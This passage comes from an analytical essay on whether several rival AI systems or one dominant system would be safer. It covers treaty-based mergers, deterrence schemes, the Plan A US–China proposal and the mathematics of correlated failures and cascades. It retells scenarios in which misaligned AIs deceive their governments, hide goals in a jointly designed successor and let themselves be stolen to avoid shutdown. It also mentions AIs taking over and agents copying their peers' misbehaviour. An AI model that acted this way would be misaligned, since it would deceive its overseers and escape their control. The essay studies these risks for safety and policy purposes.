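One side could also come to dominate without any discovery, by growing faster, and small differences between powers matter far more once AI has made all of them grow quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay about a proposed treaty between the United States and China, gives an example in which AI lets the American economy grow by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 per cent. If the two economies started at the same size, the American one would be about nine times as large after ten years, since (2.5 ÷ 2)¹⁰ is 9.3. With growth of 3 and 2 per cent, which is closer to normal for rich countries, it would be only about 10 per cent larger.

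The same can happen in research. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, AI Futures Project, 2025) describes a race between two fictional companies, the American OpenBrain and the Chinese DeepCent. The scenario was meant as a best guess rather than a recommendation. At one point DeepCent is two months behind and has half as much computing power. Its AIs make its research 10 times as fast, while OpenBrain's make theirs 25 times as fast, so in one month OpenBrain makes 25 months of progress at the old pace and DeepCent makes 10.

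But a follower can catch up by copying the leader. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says that much of China's progress in AI comes from American progress, through public information, leaks, probable spying and training on the outputs of American models. He concludes that the United States could best slow China down by slowing down itself. If he is right, a gap like the one in the story could open only if the leader kept its secrets much better than American companies do now.

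The leader in AI may also trail in industrial production. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay critical of the treaty proposal, puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months, but notes that China makes more batteries, electricity, industrial robots, mid-range drones and many other things. An AI that ran China's factories might build robots faster than a more intelligent rival that had to build the factories first. Growth is also hard to hide, and a power that is falling behind has years to find allies, or to attack while it still can.

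### Merger by treaty

Two AIs of different strength may both do better by merging than by fighting. Suppose that A and B want the same 100 units of resources for different purposes. A would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy 20 units. If they fight, A can expect 48 units (60 per cent of 80) and B can expect 32. If they divide the resources 60 to 40 without a war, both get more. Any division that gives A between 48 and 68 units is better for both than war.

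After a simple division there would still be two armed AIs, either of which could break the agreement later. They might instead build a joint successor, a new AI that pursued both sets of goals, and hand everything over to it. They would have to choose its goals with care. The obvious formula would have the successor maximise

0.6 × (A's units) + 0.4 × (B's units)

but this would give A everything, because each unit moved from B to A raises the total by 0.2. If the successor instead maximised

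0.6 × log(A's units) + 0.4 × log(B's units)

it would give A exactly 60 units and B exactly 40. With logarithms, the first few units a side receives count for much more than its last few, so the successor would never leave either side with nothing.

A merger can also give both systems more than they would get by dividing everything 60 to 40. If A cared only about distant galaxies and B only about the next thousand years on Earth, a joint successor could give each of them nearly all it wanted. They could get the same result by trading while staying separate, but then each would have to trust the other for a thousand years.

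Before agreeing to merge, each AI would have to verify several things about the other. It would need to know the other's real strength, because the weight given to each AI's goals depends on its strength, and because an AI with a hidden data centre could join the merger and then attack. It would also need to know the other's goals, or B might pretend to value distant galaxies so that A would concede more in exchange for them. Both would have to understand the successor's design well enough to rule out a back door, and here the stronger AI would have an advantage because it could hide things the weaker one couldn't find. Each would also have to confirm that the other was giving up its old computers and weapons at the same pace. States often fail to strike bargains because they cannot verify or guarantee such things. Superintelligent AIs might do better, because an AI can in principle let another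 inspect its code, while a government has no comparable way to reveal its intentions. But today's researchers can't reliably read a model's goals from its parameters, and nobody has shown that a superintelligence could do so with a rival of equal ability.

In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, two rival AI systems merge into one. OpenBrain's Agent-5 and DeepCent's DeepCent-2 are both misaligned, and each is advising its own government. By 2029 the two countries have built huge arsenals, and they ask their AIs to help negotiate peace. The resulting treaty replaces both AIs with a jointly designed one called Consensus-1. The governments believe that it will keep the peace for the good of both countries, but its real goals are a compromise between those of the two AIs. Both countries gradually replace their old computers with tamper-evident ones that can run only Consensus-1. Because they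 do this at the same speed, neither side can gain by stopping halfway.

Gradual replacement is a clever way to give up power safely. The story explains less about how each AI learns what the other really wants, or how DeepCent-2, the weaker of the two, could be sure that Agent-5 had not hidden something in the design. It also shows that a merger can leave people out entirely. The weight given to each party's goals depends on its power, and by then the governments only think they have power because their AIs let them.

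AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later story, describes a merger that needs less inspection. It begins with three American companies a month apart in AI development. Agent-4, an earlier misaligned AI at OpenBrain, expects its makers to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. At DeepCent, the copy meets Deep-1, which is also misaligned, and the two carry out something like a "corporate merger". They mix hundreds of thousands of their copies throughout DeepCent's operations, so neither can turn on the other without wrecking its own work. Within weeks, however, DeepCent's staff freeze every copy of Agent-4 as a precaution. People can therefore undo a merger they don't know about, as long as they own the computers.

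This story too ends with a treaty and a Consensus-1. In *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a discussion of the scenario on the forum LessWrong, a reader says the treaty lets Agent-4 use at most 25 per cent of the resources of space and Deep-2, Deep-1's successor, at most 50 per cent. People divide the rest through markets and other human institutions, and Consensus-1 has robotic police to enforce the treaty. The parties would keep separate property and goals, but the world would be a singleton, because only one agency could use force against the others.

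### When attacking does not pay

An AI that nobody can gain by attacking has less reason to merge with others, and its rivals have less reason to plan for conquest. Whether an attack is worthwhile depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with defending successfully, given equal resources. Many writers on security think attackers have the advantage because they need only one attempt to succeed. If that were always true, each power would do best to strike first, and only a stronger power above them all could keep order.

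Naci Cankaya, who works on ways to monitor AI hardware, disputed this in a 2026 essay. Plenty of rivals live side by side for long periods because those who cheat lose money, reputation or freedom. Cankaya argues that a civilisation of many independent powers can last if would-be attackers face an "attacker's dilemma", in which an attack will probably come to light and cost more than it could gain. A simple version of the idea uses three quantities: d is the chance of detection, G is the gain from an undetected attack and L is the loss if the attack comes to light. Attacking pays only if

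(1 − d) × G > d × L

If an attacker would lose three times as much when caught as it would gain by succeeding, a chance of detection above 25 per cent is enough to deter it, assuming it weighs expected losses against expected gains.

Detection may also be easier than it looks, because a defender needs to notice only one step of an attack. If an attack takes 20 steps, and each independently carries a 5 per cent risk of exposure, defenders have a 64 per cent chance of noticing it. Cankaya adds that larger attacks tend to leave more traces, that any member of a conspiracy can expose it, as Edward Snowden exposed American surveillance, and that defenders can keep attackers unsure of how much defenders can see. Some powers will attack anyway, out of spite or because they have misjudged the odds. Cankaya thinks the outcome then depends on whether the powers that want to cooperate are strong enough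 together.

The argument fits today's states and companies quite well, but L is a problem when the attacker is superintelligent. If an AI destroyed all its rivals in an afternoon, nobody would be left to punish it, even if everyone had seen it happen. A reader of Cankaya's essay objected that a superintelligence could also build factories underground or in space, where its rivals couldn't see them, and keep building until it had a weapon they couldn't survive. Copies of one AI might also be less likely than human conspirators to inform on one another. The attacker's dilemma would hold among superintelligences only if they got better at watching one another as fast as they got better at hiding.

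### Deterrence between AI powers

Deterrence, by contrast, leaves each side open to attack and relies on fear of retaliation. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, applied this idea to superintelligence under the name "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. A state that saw a rival close to AI dominance would sabotage the rival's project with cyberattacks on its training runs or, at the extreme, missile strikes on its data centres. Since every major power could do this, none could expect to reach dominance, and none would gain by trying. The three thought the major powers were already more or less in this position and wanted to make it more stable, for instance by agreeing on inspections and placing data centres far from cities.

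*On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post that explains the proposal, argues that a controlled superintelligence might give its owner a "strategic monopoly on power". To gain that monopoly, the owner would probably have to undermine nuclear deterrence, which the post calls a high bar. The post also accepts that powerful states can deter one another but cannot reliably deter terrorists, so it recommends that governments track advanced chips much as they track nuclear material.

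The most serious objection is that an approaching superintelligence gives no clear warning signal. In the discussion under *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, its author contrasts this with a nuclear launch, which both sides know radar stations can detect. Governments would have to rely on a panel of experts, "notorious for disagreeing among themselves", to tell them when the danger had arrived. If they waited for the experts to agree, they might act too late, but acting sooner could mean bombing a harmless research project in a country with nuclear weapons.

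A sabotaged project may also start again within months, because destroying its data centre doesn't erase the methods that its staff remember or have stored on backup drives. And the scheme deters states from building a superintelligence. Once several exist, deterrence would continue only if each remained vulnerable, but each would have a strong reason to protect itself by spreading copies around the world or beyond it.

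If every AI could easily defend itself, none could easily conquer its rivals, but the rivals also couldn't easily sabotage an AI that was about to outgrow them. MAIM therefore needs attacks on AI projects to be easy, while Cankaya's plural civilisation needs attacks to be too risky to be worthwhile. A world could perhaps have both if data centres stayed fragile while cities and armies became hard to attack, but nothing guarantees this, so somebody would have to arrange it.

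### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Kokotajlo, has tried to design such an arrangement in *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026. Teslo called this proposal the most concrete account of a handover. It tells a story in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race and delay superintelligence until 2040. The group recommends the deal, and the events that follow are its prediction of the deal's effects.

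Kokotajlo sums up the plan in four principles:

- Buy time, by banning "intelligence explosions" in which automated AI research rapidly speeds itself up.
- Make AI research fully transparent, so that anyone can see how companies train their models. Customers' conversations would be a separate matter.
- Spread AI widely, so that no company or government has a monopoly.
- Keep progress reversible, so that if the deal collapses, the new data centres built under it do not make the next race even faster.

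The third principle follows largely from the first two, because other companies will catch up if nobody can race ahead and everybody can read the leaders' research. In the story, dozens of companies around the world reach the front of the field, and each country regulates its own. By the mid-2030s the companies' AIs match the best human experts, and governments hold them at that level while the AIs work on alignment. The countries also limit how fast their economies may grow, so that none outgrows the rest.

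The fourth principle leads to "mutually assured compute destruction", which gives each country the means to destroy the other's new data centres. The chips might need a regular code from the rival country to keep working, so the rival could stop them by withholding it. Or the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the other side could seize them with less risk of a world war. Kokotajlo would use both methods, in case one fails. In the discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, Hendrycks complained that the group had taken up the idea behind MAIM without credit. The two schemes share a logic, but Plan A adds a treaty and much better information, which would partly answer the objection about the warning signal.

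### Whether the deal would hold

The plan assumes that both countries will cheat if they can. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that China favours AI arms control because it means to break the rules while the United States keeps them, as Germany did after the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union did in the Cold War. This is a good reason to reject a treaty based on trust, but a weaker reason to reject one with inspections. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, argue that the two countries would not need new monitoring technology, because they could give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies.

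Inspectors would still miss some chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group behind Plan A estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo replies to people who find this too optimistic that if a secret project could reach superintelligence in two years with so few chips, the big companies could do it in a few months with all of theirs, which would make a deal even more urgent. This is a fair argument for choosing a deal over a race, but it does not make the deal itself any safer.

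A secret project might also discover a method that needs far fewer chips. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* answers this worry partly by saying that such leaps have been rare, but that record comes from research done by people. In the story, billions of expert-level AIs are working by the mid-2030s, and a hidden 1.5 per cent of the chips could run many of them. This would be a smaller version of Bostrom's second transition.

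The threat to destroy data centres may not be credible. Luisa Rodriguez raised this objection, which came from the researcher Tom Davidson, when she interviewed Kokotajlo. A country that destroyed its rival's computers would lose its own in return, and by then much of its economy would depend on them, so it might prefer to let the rival cheat. Kokotajlo agreed this could happen, especially if the rival's project seemed probably safe, and that the other countries could then only hope for the best. He thinks even this would be better than the race he otherwise expects. Davidson would stop building new data centres and let software improve instead, so that there would be no huge stock of chips ready to use if the deal collapsed. Kokotajlo finds this reasonable but prefers his own version, because countries can destroy chips but cannot "uninvent" software.

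The opposite danger is that a country would carry out the threat too readily. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* suggests that China might destroy everyone's computers because its own economy depends on them less, or that an unstable American president might do it on impulse. It also objects that the deal has no procedure for settling disputes. In the story's own example, a Chinese company finds a way for AIs to keep learning on the job, American regulators consider it dangerous, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until they agree on a ban. Kokotajlo replies that he would welcome a better procedure and that arguing over visible research is still better than racing in secret. He is probably right about that, but each government would be giving the other the power to wreck its economy, and will want to know the rules before it signs.

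The group gives something like Plan A a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent even if it does. Together these figures imply a 4 to 17 per cent chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids total catastrophe. Kokotajlo's greatest worry is that regulators will approve a dangerous AI by mistake, and he ranks a breakdown of the deal second.

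The group has also run about ten role-playing exercises that start from an informal agreement between the two countries. Kokotajlo reports that these went much better on average than exercises without an agreement, though some ended badly. In roughly two, governments limited computing power without checking how companies used it, alignment research stalled, and a new American administration then let companies race to build a superintelligence, which took over. In another, the AIs were aligned, but the American president made himself dictator and divided the world with China's leader. These outcomes are guesses by players who know the plan well, so they are more useful for finding ways the plan could fail than for estimating how often it would.

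### What happens in 2040

In Plan A, several AI systems stay separate mainly because progress is slow. Kokotajlo says that a six-month gap between companies is "not that big of a deal" without an intelligence explosion. But in the story, an intelligence explosion begins in 2040, the same year superintelligence arrives, which removes the main protection against a single winner.

Dozens of nearly equal companies would help at that point, since a would-be conqueror would have to beat them all. Open research would keep the leads small, but it would also reveal who is ahead, which favours attack in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model. The plan relies mainly on the AIs being aligned by then, but AIs aligned with rival governments could still be enemies.

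In his essay, Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, expects each country, or the companies and people in it, to give AIs its own values. The AIs would then settle their conflicts through "incomprehensible economic bargaining". Around 2040, people would give the AIs control of what he calls the sovereignty layer of government, once they were very certain that the AIs were aligned. Presidents would still make day-to-day policy, but AIs would have the final say over things like nuclear missiles and could refuse to take part in a coup. In his story, the explosion would come soon afterwards, although he would let the AIs wait until 2100 if they needed the time to make it safe.

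If each country's AI controlled only that country's weapons, the world would still be multipolar when the intelligence explosion began, and the AIs would have to agree on how fast each could improve. If the AIs controlled the weapons jointly and could overrule any country, they would form a singleton. Alexander's reasons for the handover support joint control, because he wants the handover to remove the risks of nuclear war, cheating and a collapse of the deal, and an AI with authority over only one country cannot remove them all.

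Plan A would then keep power divided for roughly a decade and end in a merger by treaty, even though it aims to avoid monopolies and rejects a global regulator. Many companies, countries and sets of values could survive under the joint authority. The decade of spreading AI around would still matter a great deal, because the terms of a merger depend on how much power each party has. A bargain among dozens of AIs from many countries would probably give weight to far more people's wishes than one between OpenBrain's AI and DeepCent's.

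## What happens when separate systems make separate mistakes

As long as several AI systems stay separate, each can make mistakes that the others do not. How the systems' decisions combine determines whether this is an advantage over a single system whose mistakes nobody else can catch, and how large that advantage is.

Suppose that five systems each fail on 10 per cent of problems and that their errors are independent. If the five vote and the majority's answer prevails, the group fails only when at least three of them fail on the same problem. There are ten ways to pick which three fail and five ways to pick which four, so the chance is

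10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

or 0.86 per cent, less than a tenth of the failure rate of one system. Now suppose that one failure is enough for disaster. The group is safe only if all five succeed, so the chance of disaster is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. That is four times as bad as having one system.

Five systems could vote on whether a new medicine is safe, whether a bridge design is sound or how to settle a lawsuit, and one bad vote would do no harm. But if any one of the five released an engineered virus by mistake, the good judgement of the other four would come too late to prevent the release. The same is true of starting a nuclear war or building a more capable successor with the wrong goals.

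In other decisions, each system risks only its own share. *Don't put all your eggs in one basket*, an essay on designing friendly AI, imagines someone who must carry 50 eggs to a kitchen, either in one big basket or in five trips with ten eggs each. If the cook needs 30 eggs, the carrier can drop two of the small baskets and still succeed. If the cook needs all 50, the carrier fails by dropping even one. With a 10 per cent chance of dropping the basket on any trip, the sums are the same as before. Five trips leave the first cook short 0.86 per cent of the time and the second cook 41 per cent of the time, while the big basket leaves either of them short 10 per cent of the time.

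The essay advises anyone facing the second cook to find more eggs beforehand. One spare basket, for six trips in total, cuts the chance of failure from 41 to about 11 per cent, and two spare baskets cut it to under 3 per cent. Grain stores and backup power stations work this way. A world of several AIs could also survive many more mistakes if it had plenty of spares, but there is no spare for the human species.

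The 0.86 per cent chance of a wrong majority assumes that a system that loses a vote accepts the result. In a multipolar order, it may act anyway. Where one system acting alone could do irreparable harm, the relevant figure is therefore the 41 per cent chance that at least one system errs. A singleton could get the benefit of voting without rival powers by putting five separately built systems on a committee and holding them to the result.

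### Problems that are hard for everyone

Systems can also fail together without copying each other or having any contact, because some problems are harder than others. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out how this affects the safety gained from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and a vote among the versions decides the output.

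Imagine a large population of programmers who could each write the program. For any given input, let θ be the share of their programs that would get it wrong. If someone picks two of the programs at random, both will fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

chance that both fail = p² + variance of θ

where p is the average failure rate of one program. Independence would give p² alone. The variance measures how unevenly difficulty is spread over the inputs, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications, so separately written programs should be expected to fail together more often than independence predicts.

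They compare the situation to tossing two similar coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40 per cent of the time, and under another 60 per cent. If someone picks one of the conditions at random and tosses both coins under it, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26 per cent of the time rather than 25. This happens because the coins share the condition, even though neither affects the other.

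The effect is much larger if difficulty varies more. Suppose each of the five AI systems fails 55 per cent of the time on the same tenth of problems and 5 per cent of the time on the rest. Each system still fails on 10 per cent of problems overall, but the variance of θ is 0.0225, so two systems both fail 3.25 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent. A majority of the five fails 59 per cent of the time on the hard problems and about 6 per cent of the time overall, which is seven times as often as under independence.

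| Outcome, with five systems that each fail 10% of the time | Independent errors | A tenth of problems hard for all | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one fails | 41% | 30% | 10% |
| At least three fail | 0.86% | 6.0% | 10% |
| All five fail | 0.001% | 0.5% | 10% |

When systems find the same problems hard, voting is less useful, but disaster is also less likely where one system's failure is enough to cause it, because the same number of failures falls on fewer problems. People who say that AI systems should be as different from one another as possible are thinking of cases where the systems vote, or where the world could survive losing the share that one system controls. If any one of five systems could decide to release a virus, five identical systems would be safer than five different ones, provided all were equally prone to error.

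Adding more voters does not necessarily help either. In this example, a majority fails 6.4 per cent of the time with three systems, 6.0 with five, 6.1 with seven and about 8.4 with 101, and the failure rate approaches 10 per cent as more systems are added. Most systems are wrong on the hard problems, so a larger vote gives the wrong answer more reliably. Eckhardt and Lee constructed a similar case in which seven versions were the best number. They also proved that voting beats a single version on average if no input causes more than half the population of versions to fail.

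A vote among superintelligent systems would therefore be most dangerous on questions that most of them get wrong. There may be very few such questions, but problems nobody has faced before are the most likely to be among them, and the systems' agreement on those problems would look reassuring.

Even a mild overlap in mistakes can greatly increase the number of programs needed for very high reliability. In another of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, about 99 per cent of inputs cause no program to fail, no input defeats more than a tenth of the programs, and a single program fails about twice in 10,000 uses. A designer who assumed the programs failed independently would use five versions to bring the failure rate below one in a billion by voting, but seventeen are needed.

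Systems are less likely to fail together if they find different problems hard. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller extended the model to programs written by different methods and showed that using different methods makes simultaneous failure less likely. The covariance between the two methods' difficulties replaces the variance, and it can be negative. Suppose that one AI system is weak on one tenth of problems and a second, built quite differently, is weak on a different tenth. As before, each fails on 55 per cent of the problems it is weak on and 5 per cent of the rest. Both then fail on only 0.75 per cent of problems, compared with 1 per cent if their failures were independent. AI companies that hire from the same universities and train on much the same text are probably closer to the first model than to this one, but how close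 would have to be measured.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

When Eckhardt and Lee wrote their paper, engineers already relied on separately written programs. Two such programs helped control the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Swedish State Railways also used two programs for signals around Gothenburg, and the lights turned red if the programs' outputs differed.

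Both systems act only if all the programs agree. If five independent systems each wrongly approved 10 per cent of harmful proposals, only one harmful proposal in 100,000 would get past all five. But if each also wrongly rejected 10 per cent of good proposals, at least one would object to a good proposal 41 per cent of the time. Railways can tolerate that because a train stopped at a red light is safe. The rule suits AI systems deciding whether to release something new into the world much better than AI systems responding to an epidemic, where doing nothing can also cause harm.

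These designs all relied on the assumption that programs written independently would fail independently. The best-known test of this assumption is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, which meant checking fifteen conditions, many of them geometrical. Each had to pass its own set of 200 random tests before all 27 ran on the same million random cases. Knight and Leveson compared 241 outputs per case with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

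Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and six of those never failed. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have been expected to fail together on about 126 of the million cases, given their individual failure rates. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those cases eight programs failed at once.

About half the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not on a computer with limited precision. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different arrangements. The problem itself seems to have led people to make the same mistakes. Shared faults turned up at both universities, so a common teacher does not explain them, and the most experienced real-time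 programmer in the group had several.

The experiment tested one short program, written mostly by people with little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that nobody should calculate the benefits of voting by assuming that versions fail independently, but they did not conclude that voting is useless.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems instead of students and found 429 cases of joint failure, where 115 would be expected if failures were independent. They then had every trio of their 48 programs vote. On average, a single program failed on 387 of the million cases and a trio on 131. If the programs had failed independently, the average trio would have failed less than once. Yet the worst trio failed only 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. Voting eliminated almost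 all the mistakes peculiar to one program but not the shared ones, roughly as the theory predicts.

### What rivals do about a mistake

These experiments end when a program gives its answer. In a world run by several AI systems, if one made a mistake, the others would respond, and their response could matter more than the mistake.

Suppose one of five systems wrongly concludes that the world's wheat harvest will fail and starts buying grain. A rival with better forecasts might contain the mistake by explaining it, or by selling enough from its own stores to keep prices down. Or it might exploit the mistake by saying nothing and selling at a high price. A rival with worse forecasts might copy the purchases, reasonably assuming that the buyer has information it lacks. A rival that knew the harvest was fine might also buy, because the price was about to rise. The last two responses both turn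 one system's error into a general shortage, though only the copier shares the mistake about the harvest. If tensions were higher, a rival might even interpret the hoarding as preparation for war.

A competitor has a strong reason to look for another system's mistakes, perhaps stronger than a colleague has, but a weaker reason to mention them. Cankaya argues that a defender needs to notice only one step of an attack. The same holds for mistakes, provided that whoever notices is willing to speak and the others are willing to listen.

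Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tested how well today's models notice conflicting reports and take them into account. In one experiment, an AI agent had to make decisions, such as which route to take, from the reports of four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent, but the reports overlapped, so it could identify the liar from contradictions. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of the most capable model, Claude Mythos 5, stayed near 85 per cent, while that of the weaker Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent.

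In another experiment, groups of four agents discussed a choice and then voted. The facts they all knew pointed to the wrong option, and the facts that would have corrected this were divided among them. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups of other models. One agent with all the facts was right almost every time. So a system can have information that would prevent a mistake and still not prevent it, because it doesn't speak up or because the others prefer what they already agree on. Rivals with secrets to keep would share less than these agents did, since the agents in each group were copies of one model and were trying to help the group succeed.

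The most capable model did far better than the rest on both tests. This is some reason to hope that superintelligent systems would be good at this, but it is weaker evidence about whether they would use that ability.

### The arithmetic of cascades

Copying and reaction can both continue beyond the first step. The simplest model gives every mistake the same average number of further mistakes that it triggers, R. The first mistake triggers R more, those trigger R² between them, and so on, so the expected total is

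1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

as long as R is below 1. The total is 2 at R = 0.5, 10 at R = 0.9 and 100 at R = 0.99. At R = 1 or above the sum has no limit, and a cascade may continue until something outside the model stops it.

The number of mistakes varies widely around this average. If mistakes trigger one another at random, following a Poisson distribution, then at R = 0.9 about four in ten first mistakes trigger nothing. The average is still ten because a few trigger hundreds. People could therefore see many harmless mistakes and conclude that a world of AI systems was robust when it was quite close to the point where mistakes could spread without limit.

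Containment works by lowering R. Suppose each mistake would trigger 1.5 others if nobody intervened, but rivals catch some mistakes before they trigger anything. If the rivals catch 40 per cent, R is 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 and the expected total is 10 mistakes. If they catch two thirds, R is 0.5 and the total is 2. If they catch less than one third, R is above 1. A moderate improvement in catching mistakes can therefore greatly reduce how many happen, which is an argument for spending on it even when most mistakes look trivial.

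Each additional system can catch mistakes, but it can also copy them or react to them. With only five systems, copying stops once all five believe the same false thing, and the formula then overstates the total. Reactions, however, can continue indefinitely because two systems can keep responding to each other.

Economists use the same arithmetic for financial markets, where some price changes respond to news and others respond to earlier price changes. *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015) explains that each piece of outside news sets off R / (1 − R) further price changes on average, and that R is also the share of all price changes that respond to earlier ones. Filimonov and Sornette were the first to measure R, using futures on an American share index. In *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (2012), they found that R had risen between 1998 and 2010, and that growth in trading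 did not explain the rise.

### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. According to the official inquiry, the collapse began when a trader used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, to protect an existing investment. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the program sold at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

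High-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts and began reselling them to one another. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200, according to the inquiry's report, quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. These trades all counted as volume, and the first program tied its sales to volume, so the more the other programs traded among themselves, the faster it was set to sell.

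About 8,000 securities lost as much as 15 per cent before rebounding. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that some people in the business were not convinced by the official explanation, and it may well be incomplete. But if it is broadly right, every program followed its instructions, and the only thing resembling a mistake was a selling rule that ignored the price. Testing each program separately would probably have found nothing wrong.

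Afterwards regulators introduced "circuit breakers" for single shares. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), every American exchange must stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moves by 10 per cent within five minutes. In the model, a pause lowers R because it gives people time to see that a price fell only because earlier falls had prompted more selling.

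Circuit breakers depend on an authority that can halt all the exchanges together. If only one exchange stopped, traders would move to the others. Rival superintelligences would have no authority above them to order a pause, so they would have to agree in advance on one and on a way to ensure that none of them used it to get ahead. They would also need to choose its length carefully, because five minutes is a long time for machines that act in milliseconds but may be too short for the people they are supposed to serve.

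### Cascades among AI agents

AI agents have already produced smaller failures of the same sort. In one of Anthropic's experiments, several agents had to get jobs through a computer system with limited capacity and had no way to coordinate. They set up programs that asked for a place in the queue 30 times a second. Asking more often makes sense for one agent if the others don't, but all of them did it, and this clogged the queue. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

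Anthropic suggests giving agents a common forum where they can agree on rules, which may work if the agents want to cooperate. The experiment shows how quickly agents can ruin a shared resource even when each behaves sensibly, but these agents were similar and had just met. Long-standing rivals would have had time to work out rules for the queue, as states have for fishing grounds and radio frequencies, although states sometimes break those rules.

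Copying has its own experimental record. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted one false statement in teams of AI agents that work from each other's messages and followed it from round to round. They calculate a version of R as

R ≈ β × ρ / δ

Here β is the chance that an agent adopts the false statement from another agent in one round, and δ is the chance that an agent that has adopted the statement drops it. The term ρ measures how densely the agents are connected. If every agent reads the messages of four others, ρ is 4.

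For teams without a central agent, the best fit was β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. Agents rarely corrected the error, and were about fifteen times as likely to pick it up from a neighbour as to drop it. R would be about 15 even if each agent read only one other. By the end, the false statement had spread to between 82 and 100 per cent of the agents in the fitted model, depending on how the team was organised.

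Xie and colleagues had more encouraging results when they added a layer of software that traces each claim to its source and steps in when a doubtful one starts to spread. It kept the error from taking over in at least 89 per cent of runs. A rival AI would presumably be slower than a teammate to believe what it read, which lowers β. But it would also be less willing to reveal the sources of its claims, which the remedy depends on knowing.

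Agents can copy each other's misbehaviour as well as their false statements. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes real cases from 2026 in which agents took their peers' misbehaviour as a reason to misbehave themselves.

### The case for second chances

The flash crash did little lasting damage, and regulators learned from it. The best argument for having several AI systems is that most of their mistakes might also be recoverable and instructive. If one system turns out badly, others can limit the damage, and whoever builds the next one will know more. With a singleton, the first serious error in its goals could leave nobody with the power to correct it.

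People rarely solve hard problems at the first attempt, and alignment is a good example. The language models of the 2020s surprised almost everyone, so researchers in 2015 could hardly have worked out how to align them in advance. Researchers found methods that work tolerably well by trying things on weaker models first. If no single AI ever gains a decisive advantage, people can keep learning from each generation of systems what to fix in the next.

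Not every system has to be good, either. Human societies generally survive their many dangerous members because other people outnumber them and can act together. Aligned AIs might police misaligned ones in the same way. Barak hopes for roughly this when he proposes keeping aligned AIs ahead. The discussion of his earlier post *Six thoughts on AI safety* includes a modest version of the same idea, that some detection will always be necessary if a small fraction of AIs are misaligned. Mowshowitz reports that Barak does not expect the present course to succeed, and thinks people would quickly lose control if it continued.

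The arithmetic at the start of this discussion shows how much Barak's edge matters. Suppose that each of five systems has a 10 per cent chance of being misaligned, independently of the others. If it takes a majority of misaligned systems to overpower the rest, the chance of disaster is 0.86 per cent. If the most capable system can always get its way, the chance is 10 per cent, the same as with one system. If any single misaligned system can cause a disaster, the chance is 41 per cent. Keeping the aligned systems ahead brings the risk closer to 0.86 per cent, while weapons that favour the attacker bring it closer to 41 per cent.

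These numbers rest on the assumption that developers are fairly good at alignment. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's thought experiment, each AI has only a 10 per cent chance of being *aligned*, so the chance that at least one of five is aligned is 41 per cent. Someone who thinks alignment will usually fail can reasonably prefer several systems to one, as long as one aligned system would be strong enough to protect people from four others, which seems doubtful.

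More modestly, the egg-carrying essay suggests using several imperfect AIs as advisers on which system, if any, to trust with more power. Their goals could be flawed as long as most of them were honest about what they expected each candidate to do. If each of five advisers had an independent 70 per cent chance of being honest, the chance that a majority were honest would be about 84 per cent. But the essay also gives conditions under which releasing only the best candidate is safer. These include that a system which secretly improves itself could soon out-think all the others together, and that people have too little influence early on to affect which system wins.

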